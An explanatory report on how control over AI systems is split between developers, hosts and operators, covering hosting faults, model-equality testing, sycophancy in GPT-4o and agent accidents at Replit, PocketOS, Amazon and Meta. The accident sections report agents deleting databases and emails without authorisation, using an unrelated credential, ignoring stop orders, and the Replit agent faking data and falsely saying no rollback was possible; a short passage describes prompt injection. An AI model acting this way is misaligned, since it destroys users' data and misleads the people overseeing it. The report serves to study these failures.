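# Loss of control over AI systems on third-party platforms: accidents, investigations and what they show

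## Who controls an AI system on another company's platform

In its everyday sense, loss of control over an AI system on a third-party platform means that the system does something nobody running it wanted while it is running on or connected to computers its developer does not manage. The platform may belong to a cloud provider that sells access to many companies' models, a software firm whose product is built around one of those models, or a contractor that tests what a model can do. Several companies therefore affect what a single system does, and each can usually see and change only its own part. Most of the cases that drew attention in 2026 happened in tests or in companies' internal use, where control is divided differently than in ordinary customer use.

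### Parts and parties

A *model* is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. It takes in text or images and produces text, and on its own it cannot delete a file or send a message. It becomes an *agent* when other software connects it to *tools*, programs that search the web, run code or change a database, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The software that runs the loop, the *harness*, turns the model's output into actions and returns the outcomes to the model as new input. When a coding agent is fixing a bug, for example, the model might produce a command to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and returns the error message,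 and the model produces its next attempt. A company can also add a checkpoint to the harness that holds an action until a person approves it.

An agent needs a *credential*, such as a password or a digital key, to act on another computer system. It can do roughly what its credentials allow, including any it finds by chance. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. *Safeguards* are the filters, monitors and standing instructions applied to a model in normal use. A *log* is a record of what the system received, produced and did, and each company normally keeps one only for the part that ran on its own machines.

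The *developer* is the company that trained the model. A *host* runs the platform on which a model is served, given tools or tested, so a cloud provider and the maker of a coding application are both hosts. The *operator* puts the system to work and sets its instructions and permissions, while the *user* makes requests of it and is often an employee or customer of the operator. A *testing firm* tests models, sometimes as the operator and sometimes only as the host of the test environment. An *affected outsider* is a person or company whose systems the agent reaches without their consent. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a developer that runs its own agents on its own servers is also the host and operator.

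The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the fullest published attempt to divide responsibility for AI systems. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, and its contributors included Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM. The framework lists eight roles, from model provider to end user, but none for a testing firm or an affected outsider. The omission is understandable in a guide for companies that buy and sell AI services, since an outsider has no contract with any of them. But it makes the framework least useful when an agent leaves its test environment.

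### Five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and offers access through a chat product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or an interface (an API) that lets customers' software send requests to the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer in that position can respond to a dangerous model. It can block particular users, limit how many requests they make, filter outputs, remove features, forbid certain uses and, as a last resort, shut the model down.

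In a cloud marketplace, a cloud company offers models from many developers alongside its servers and storage. The same model may be run by different companies on different marketplaces. On Bedrock, the marketplace run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the developer delivers the model and AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS alone owns and operates, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates the service for its Claude models on Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, whether the customer chooses Microsoft's infrastructure or Anthropic's own. Microsoft supplies the sign-in system and the controls over which employees may use the model.

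An application built on someone else's model adds another host. A software firm writes the harness, chooses the tools and decides which actions need a person's approval, while the model runs on the developer's servers or through a marketplace. Microsoft divides such systems into three layers: the platform, where the model runs; the application, which connects the model to data and other software; and usage, where people use it. Its general rule is that whoever performs a task is responsible for the security of that task.

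Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so a customer can rent a bare server and do everything else itself. According to Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, that customer has to secure the weights and the software around them, and the cloud company is generally not responsible for flaws in a model that a customer chooses to run. The developer has no practical control over such a copy. O'Brien and his co-authors therefore exclude open models from their proposals, because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

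The remaining arrangement is a test environment run by a contractor. The contractor builds a set of tasks, perhaps in a simulated company network, and the developer's model works through them as an agent. Either company may start the runs, so either may be the operator. The developer may also have switched off some safeguards so that the test measures the worst the model can do rather than how well the filters work. Because the sandbox belongs to the contractor and the model to the developer, whichever company starts a run relies on the other's description of its part.

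### Control as four abilities

In most of these arrangements, the question of who is in control has no single answer. It is easier to answer when divided into who can limit what the system may do, who can see what it does, who can stop it, and who can undo the result. These four abilities roughly match the middle stages of the ordinary security lifecycle that Microsoft recommends for AI, in which a company protects, detects, responds and recovers.

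A developer or host can *limit* an AI system by restricting what the model produces, through training and filters. An operator or application company can limit what that output is able to affect, through credentials, approval steps and sandboxes. This second kind of limit matters more as agents gain independence. CoSAI grades agents from level 0, which only supply information, to level 5, where people review decisions afterwards. At level 2 a person still approves the plan, but at level 4 people handle only exceptions, so nobody routinely checks the actions that a badly drawn permission allows.

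Seeing what an agent does requires a log and a person or program to examine it. CoSAI asks for agent logs to include, besides questions and answers, the agent's identity, each tool call with its exact parameters, messages between agents, human interventions, and attempts to cross a boundary. Most of this additional information originates in the harness. The company serving the model has the input and output text, which may include the commands but does not necessarily show what they did on a remote machine.

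Access to customers' prompts on Amazon Bedrock has changed within months. In June 2026, the terms in AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs and keep them for up to 30 days. Anthropic said its retention rules were stricter because the models were more capable, and some of their capabilities could serve malicious as well as benign purposes. AWS has since stopped sharing the data. It now retains the data itself and may review it where the model's developer requires human review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it stores only the traffic that an automatic classifier flags. The checks on OpenAI traffic run offline, after the model has answered,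 so they can detect a problem but not prevent its first occurrence.

*Stopping* an AI system can mean anything from ending one run to withdrawing a model from every customer, depending on who does it. CoSAI says every autonomous agent should have an immediate override, with the application's maker building it and the deploying organisation setting its rules. In CoSAI's example scheme, responses range from automated guidance after a minor breach to a halt within seconds after a safety violation. For the most independent agents, it also calls for testing the kill switch every month or after each deployment. A developer acting alone usually has less targeted options, such as closing an account.

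*Undoing* gets the least attention of the four. O'Brien and colleagues use "recovery" to mean repairing the model and restoring the service, which doesn't bring back a file the model has already destroyed. Only someone with a good copy of the data can restore it. A company can cancel a stolen password, but nobody can undo some results, such as a stranger having read a document.

The table shows who ordinarily holds each ability. Contracts and settings can shift any cell.

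| Arrangement | Limit | See | Stop | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, through safeguards and account limits; operator, through the permissions it grants | Developer, for prompts and outputs; operator, for its own systems | Developer, for an account or the whole model; operator, for its own run | Operator, from backups |
| Cloud marketplace | Developer, through training; host, through filters and access rules; operator, through permissions | Host and operator; the developer only if it runs the model or the host shares data | Host and operator; the developer directly only if it runs the model | Operator, sometimes with the host's backups |
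| Application on someone else's model | Application company, through tools and approval steps; operator, through credentials; developer, through safeguards | Application company, for the agent's steps; whoever serves the model, for its inputs and outputs | Application company and operator, for a run; whoever serves the model, for the application's access | Operator or whoever stores its data; application company, if it keeps restore points |
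| Open-weight model on a rented server | Operator; host, for the network and hardware only | Operator; host, for machine activity but normally not prompts | Operator; host, by switching off the server; not the developer | Operator, from backups |
| Contractor's test environment | Contractor, through the sandbox and network; developer, through its choice of model and safeguards | Contractor, for the environment; developer, for the model's output if it serves the model | Either company, for its own part | Contractor, inside the environment only |

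An affected outsider doesn't appear in any cell of the table. It can defend and repair its own systems, but it has no say over the agent's permissions, has no right to the logs unless somebody grants one, and often has no way of knowing whom to ask to stop the agent.

A party can also be accountable for something it has limited power to control. CoSAI's framework holds that each component should have exactly one accountable party, and its tables make the model provider accountable for content filtering and for the model's auditability. Yet on Bedrock the provider cannot read customers' prompts. It can filter only in advance, through how it built the model and the software it delivered, and it depends on AWS to notice when that fails. The principle of one accountable party is also hard to keep. For a fully managed application, the framework's own summary marks the customer's part as "shared"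 in four of the five layers. The framework leaves penalties and compensation to contracts and the law.

Another approach is to hold one party accountable for everything. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner", who has final accountability for all of an agent's actions and cannot delegate it. CoSAI, by contrast, moves accountability towards application makers and agent platforms as agents become more independent. A single owner is easier for an injured party to find, but may be unable to see another company's logs or shut off anything on its servers, because being the owner grants neither power. Reid and colleagues describe this problem for agents that interact across organisations, where each boundary puts the controls further beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent. A single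 agent that calls on tools at several companies faces much the same difficulty.

### One agent, three companies

Suppose an online shop, the operator, uses a coding agent to tidy up its software. One company makes the application that includes the agent, a second provides the model, and a third hosts the database that holds the shop's orders. The agent is supposed to delete test data, but it sends the database a command that deletes live orders.

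The shop had the best chance to limit the damage, because it could have issued a credential that worked only on the test data. The application company could have required a person's approval before any deletion, and the database company could have offered a delay before deletions become final. The model's developer had less control than its importance suggests, because commands to delete records are routine in programming and a filter that examines only text may be unable to tell a live database from a test copy.

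After an incident, no single company has a complete record of what happened. The application's log contains the sequence of steps. The developer's log contains what the model received and produced, if the developer served the model and kept the data. The database company's log contains which command arrived, when, and under which credential. All three companies must cooperate to connect these records.

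The shop or the application company can stop the agent by ending the run. The shop can also cancel the credential, which works even if the agent does not halt. The developer could cut off the application's access to the model, but that would interrupt all of the application's other customers. The developer cannot restore the deleted orders, and the application company can do so only if it keeps restore points. Otherwise, recovery depends on the database company or the shop having a backup that the agent could not access with the credential.

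Within the same application, one setting can change which company receives a user's requests. According to a reply in *Bedrock*, a thread on the support forum of the coding application Cursor, Claude Fable 5 was then available only through Cursor's own connection to Anthropic, whereas the older Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models could run through AWS's Bedrock service. Requests sent through Cursor's connection go to Anthropic. Requests sent through Bedrock go to AWS, and under AWS's rules Anthropic does not see them.

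### Accident, misuse and attack

An agent can delete a database by accident, through deliberate misuse or because of an attack by an outsider, and the command in the log may be identical in all three cases. In an *accident*, nobody running the system wanted the result. It is still an accident if an operator carelessly issued a credential with too much access. In *deliberate misuse*, the operator or user wants the harmful result and uses the system to get it. In an *attack by an outsider*, somebody with no authority over the system interferes with it, for example by tricking the agent.

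Prompt injection is a common attack on agents. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the operator. In a case where such an attack makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data, CoSAI holds four parties accountable despite the attacker's intent. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud platform for the isolation that contains the damage. The application's maker is accountable for input checks and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and preparing a response in advance.

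Distinguishing accidents from attacks matters because the remedies differ. Blocking a user stops that user's misuse, but it does little to prevent an accident that would happen to the next honest customer with the same settings. The remedy for an accident is narrower permissions, better barriers or changes to the model, while the remedy for an attack is to close the attacker's way in.

Tests of hacking ability make the classification harder. The operator wants the agent to attack something, but only within a *scope*, the set of actions and systems approved for the task. If the agent breaks into an outside company's computers, the company's defenders have to treat the break-in as an attack, even though it is an accident for the people running the test if they wanted the agent to stay within the scope. The outside company can't establish what they wanted because it doesn't have their instructions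 or the agent's logs.

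## When hosting changes how a model behaves

An AI system can surprise the people running it without leaving its scope or defeating any barrier. Developers test a model in a particular set-up before release, and customers rely on those results or on their own trials. Behaviour is *unexpected* here when it differs from what testing led the people responsible to expect. This usually happens because customers are no longer using the system that was tested. Sometimes the system is the same, but the tests never measured the trait that caused the trouble. The best-documented faults of this kind arose in ordinary customer use.

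### Six ways for behaviour to change

A model produces text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the host's software gives the model the conversation so far, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. Because the output depends on this software as well as the model's weights, the same weights can behave differently on different servers.

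A model's weights are billions of numbers. *Quantization* stores each of them with less precision, which lets a host run the model on less hardware and save money. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the cost of serving large models and the pressure to answer quickly give hosts an incentive to use smaller or quantized variants. Rounding the weights shifts the token probabilities slightly, so the software sometimes picks a different token, and every later token depends on that choice.

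A *prompt template* turns a conversation into the single text that the model processes, with markers to show where each speaker begins. The model learned one arrangement of markers in training. If a marker is missing, the model may continue the user's text instead of answering it.

Large services run several groups of servers with different settings. A *routing* error sends a request to a group configured for another purpose. Errors can also occur in *sampling*, the step in which the software picks a token. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and the top-p setting excludes the least likely ones. Wrong settings or faulty code can produce odd text even when the model's probabilities are correct.

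The *system prompt* is a standing instruction, usually hidden from users, that precedes every conversation. Editing one line of it can change the model's answers to many unrelated questions. A *model update* replaces the model's weights. The update is silent if the company keeps the old name and doesn't announce the change.

### Comparing hosts from the outside

A customer can't inspect a host's servers but can compare their output with that of a trusted copy of the model. Sampling makes answers vary even when nothing has changed, so a single pair of different answers doesn't prove that the model has changed. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

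Suppose a tester asks a model to choose heads or tails, ten times on a trusted copy and ten times on a host's service. The trusted copy answers "heads" eight times and the host's version only twice. The tester then randomly splits all twenty answers into two groups of ten, and repeats this thousands of times. If both sources were serving the same model, the original grouping would be like any of these random splits. But a gap of six or more appears in only about 2% of them, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. If the counts had been seven and three, about 18% of the splits would have had a gap at least as large, and the tester could have concluded very little.

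Real answers are long, and two of them rarely match exactly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore lined up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which they agreed. Let $A_{RR}$ be the average agreement between two answers from the reference copy, $A_{HH}$ between two from the host, and $A_{RH}$ between one from each. Their statistic is then

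$$D = A_{RR} + A_{HH} - 2A_{RH}$$

$D$ is close to zero when answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source. In the heads-or-tails example, two answers from the same source agree 64.4% of the time and two from different sources agree 32% of the time, so $D$ is about 0.65. Shuffling again shows how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

In trials on models the researchers had altered themselves, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten answers per prompt. It was much weaker at detecting a drop from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host), covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine hosts. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven failed,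 including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. Every endpoint at Azure passed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did.

A failed test doesn't mean the model is worse, and it doesn't identify the cause. The test statistic was only moderately correlated with differences in coding accuracy, and a host that used different sampling settings could fail as easily as one that quantized the weights. The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, since one of its authors co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The company did not see the results before publication.

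The audit is now more than two years old and is weak evidence about any particular host today. Later researchers have mostly watched for changes over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten hosts for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that these hosts return alongside the first token, which contain far more information than the token itself. They found 37 suspected changes at seven hosts, 34 affecting open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record to confirm the changes, so they counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation. When they asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

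Most hosts don't return these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that doesn't need them. They set the temperature to zero, so that the software should always pick the most likely token, and looked for prompts on which two tokens were practically tied. Small numerical variations between runs make the answers to such prompts alternate between the two tokens. Even a slight change to the model's weights tends to break the tie, so that the answers settle on one token. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for an older Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Customers who didn't follow the changelog could have received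 another model's answers under the old name without knowing it.

Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about half a dollar per endpoint per year, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle, but dishonest hosts still are. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that quantization is hard to detect from text alone, while a host can withhold probabilities or return correct ones only for queries that look like an audit. These methods are better at catching careless hosts than dishonest ones. In either case, the host can see and reverse its changes, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

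### Kimi on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, has tried to give customers and hosts a way to check whether hosting changes how the models behave. Its test, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the model's decisions about using tools with the results from Moonshot's own service. Moonshot says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that misused sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users reported. The company enforced the correct settings on its own service, then tested other hosts and found that their results often differed from its own. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests because it also sells access to Kimi, but it has published most of the test's code, which lets others check its results.

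vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's experience running Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. A fault in the prompt template sharply reduced the number of valid tool calls. On 4,000 test requests, the model produced 1,286 valid calls and no malformed ones on Moonshot's own service, but only 218 valid calls on vLLM.

The main cause was that vLLM dropped a setting without an error message. Moonshot's template needed this setting to add the text that opens the model's turn, and without that text the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM dropped the setting because, for security reasons, it passed on only those that the template's code explicitly declared, and Moonshot's code accepted this one without declaring it. Two smaller faults made things worse. vLLM converted empty messages into a form that left stray brackets in the prompt,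 and it discarded otherwise valid tool calls if their identifiers did not follow Moonshot's format.

The engineer found the main fault by building the prompt separately and sending it directly to the model, which made most of the failures disappear. After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to roughly a thousand (the post gives both 971 and 1,007), but more than 300 calls still failed the checks. In some, the model called a tool that was not available in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation.

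Moonshot's own service has a component that restricts the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The limit was part of Moonshot's hosting software and did not come with the weights, though customers might have taken it for a property of the model. Without it, an agent could call a tool that the operator had deliberately left out, and a harness that did not check the call could run it.

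An operator would have seen only an agent that rarely used its tools properly, and could reasonably have blamed the model. Moonshot could fix the template but could not install it on other companies' servers. It now offers hosts early access to new models so they can check their software before customers use the models. A full check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which a hosting company can afford but most of its customers cannot.

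### Three faults at Anthropic

Similar problems occur when the developer runs the service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. Anthropic blames only infrastructure bugs and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI platform.

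More people were affected than the share of requests suggests. About 30% of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some customers therefore had bad service for a whole session, while others saw nothing unusual.

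The other two faults occurred in sampling, and neither affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. On 25 August Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on some of its servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious errors. The third fault began when Anthropic rewrote some sampling code to fix a problem and removed an older workaround it believed was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Without the workaround, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It could not reproduce the fault on one of them, Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway.

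Users began complaining about the faults in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its regular tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which contained much of the evidence. And because the symptoms differed between platforms, the complaints looked like random variation.

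Only Anthropic could make the repairs, even for customers who had bought Claude elsewhere. It corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI until 16 September, or Bedrock until 18 September. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service, where they would have been more likely to catch the routing error.

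### Grok's instructions and a GPT-4o update

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began discussing "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered the question and then described attacks on white farmers. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok had followed that instruction.

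Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. If that account is right, the May episode was an accident for the company but not for whoever made the edit. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X's users received a Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the July one.

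Anyone on X could see that something was wrong in May, but only xAI could read the prompt and change it back. Its first remedy was to publish Grok's system prompts, as IT-Online reported, so that the public could review each change. This helps outsiders see such a fault if the published text is the text in use, but it doesn't let them stop it. The July episode came after that promise, so publication was not enough to prevent a recurrence.

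In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model itself noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the cause to training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers over correct ones. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt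 slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update.

In this case, customers therefore received the same model that OpenAI had tested, but the model departed from the company's written standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the standard has a whole section against sycophancy, and that he found it concerning to see OpenAI release a model with such clearly different goals.

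OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because it was the model's developer, host and operator. ChatGPT's users could not restore the old model themselves, even though they could see the flattery. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it.

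## When an agent damages its user's own systems

A hosting fault usually leaves a customer with bad text. An agent with tools can also delete the customer's data without breaking into anything, because the customer has already given it access. Three of the accidents in this section happened in ordinary customer use and involved a coding agent at Replit, another at PocketOS, and an email assistant named OpenClaw. Two more happened inside Amazon and Meta, where engineers were using agents for everyday work. None of the five happened during a test of what a model could do.

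### Instructions and permissions

*Authorisation* is the operator's approval for an agent to take an action. An operator can express it as an *instruction* or a *permission*. An instruction is a sentence that the harness adds to the text the model processes. It makes some outputs less likely, but if the model produces a forbidden command anyway, the harness runs it. A permission is a setting in another program, such as a database or an email service, which accepts or rejects a command regardless of the model's instructions. For example, if an agent with a read-only database account tries to delete a record, the database returns an error message and the record is not deleted.

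A permission set on the system is a barrier, whereas an instruction works only if the agent follows it. An agent that deletes a database after its user told it to change nothing has acted without authorisation, but it hasn't escaped from anything. An approval step is a barrier if the harness holds each action until a person clicks a button, but an instruction if the user has only asked the agent to check first. The two look the same to the user for as long as the agent complies, which may be weeks.

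### The code freeze at Replit

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent in ordinary language, which programmers call vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded the SaaStr community for software companies, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts and posted about his progress on X. Replit supplied the agent, the servers and the database. By then the agent apparently ran on Claude Sonnet 4, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

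TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on 17 July, his eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing was to change. Standing instructions in the file replit.md required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for explicit permission. Lemkin also gave eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr's website.

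On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had wiped the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It had run `npm run db:push` without anything stopping it. In projects of this kind, that command usually changes a database's structure to match the code, and it can destroy data in the process. When he asked why, the agent's answer was that it had "panicked" at empty query results. A model composes such explanations after the event, and this one looks exaggerated. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, it included an admission of destroying "months of work", although Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days.

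The more dangerous false statement was about recovery, because Lemkin might have believed it and given up on data that he could still recover. When he asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, the agent replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide had already described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with restoring the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin described the project as a demo app containing real data and put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

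Software companies normally keep a development database for experiments separate from the production database that holds live data. Replit used one database for both, which Lemkin had not realised, so no permission barrier kept the agent's experiments away from his live records. On 20 July Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun separating the two databases automatically. He also said that the agent would have to consult Replit's internal documentation, and that a planning-only mode would let customers discuss a project without risking changes to it. Storyboard18's *Replit CEO apologises after AI tool deletes company data, fakes 4,000 profiles* (2025) reports that Masad also pointed to an existing one-click restore and offered Lemkin a refund.

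SaaStr concluded that separate databases would have prevented the deletion. It was less satisfied about the freeze, which it said had been impossible to enforce within Replit's architecture. Planning mode would have let Lemkin keep asking the agent questions during a freeze but didn't seem to enforce one. Replit has since further restricted access to live data, and the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's current documentation. Replit's *Data recovery* adds that customers can restore a production database to an earlier point within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

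### A key in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, part of the coding application Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud host. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

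The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It found a key to Railway's API in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody had a chance to stop it.

Crane says that Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules both told the agent not to do such things. However, the rule about destructive actions that the agent quoted afterwards refers to *git* commands, which manage a program's code and don't delete database volumes. An instruction has to describe the action it is meant to prevent, and this rule didn't mention deleting volumes.

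Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. He wrote that every Railway key is effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab disagrees, because Railway also offered keys restricted to one workspace or one project. He concedes that it was not obvious which kind to choose when creating a key, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Crane also wanted keys that permit only certain operations. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access and describes only one, for third-party apps, as limited to certain operations.

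Railway's dashboard already guarded against hasty deletions by keeping deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident.

PocketOS's backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume, and the newest copy the company could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered.

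Railway later restored all the data. Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement.

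### Kiro at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, cited in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The exact instructions are not public. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions, and no second person had to approve their changes.

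Amazon describes much milder damage. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says that storage and databases were unaffected and that it received no customer inquiries. It has since required peer review for production access, but does not specify whether this applies to people, agents or both. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson said Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. Amazon does not say in its published statement whether the engineer had changed that setting.

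The two sides also disagree about how many incidents there were. A senior employee told the Financial Times that there were at least two outages and, as quoted by The Stack, called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which would be consistent with a smaller internal incident.

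### An inbox and an internal forum at Meta

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected it to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her larger main inbox.

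The failure came during *compaction*, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long task approaches that limit, the harness condenses it, and details can disappear. Dataconomy reports that this process removed Yue's safety instruction. If so, the model no longer had the instruction it appeared to disobey, but still had permission to delete emails. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, it could not have exposed the problem.

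Yue sent messages from her phone ordering the agent to stop, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it. The messages had no effect, because an order to stop is another instruction, which the agent can fail to follow. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and halt it there. It is unclear how many of the emails she recovered.

The following month, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on a company forum. The Information reported, citing internal communications and an incident report, that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive company and user data to colleagues who were not authorised to see it.

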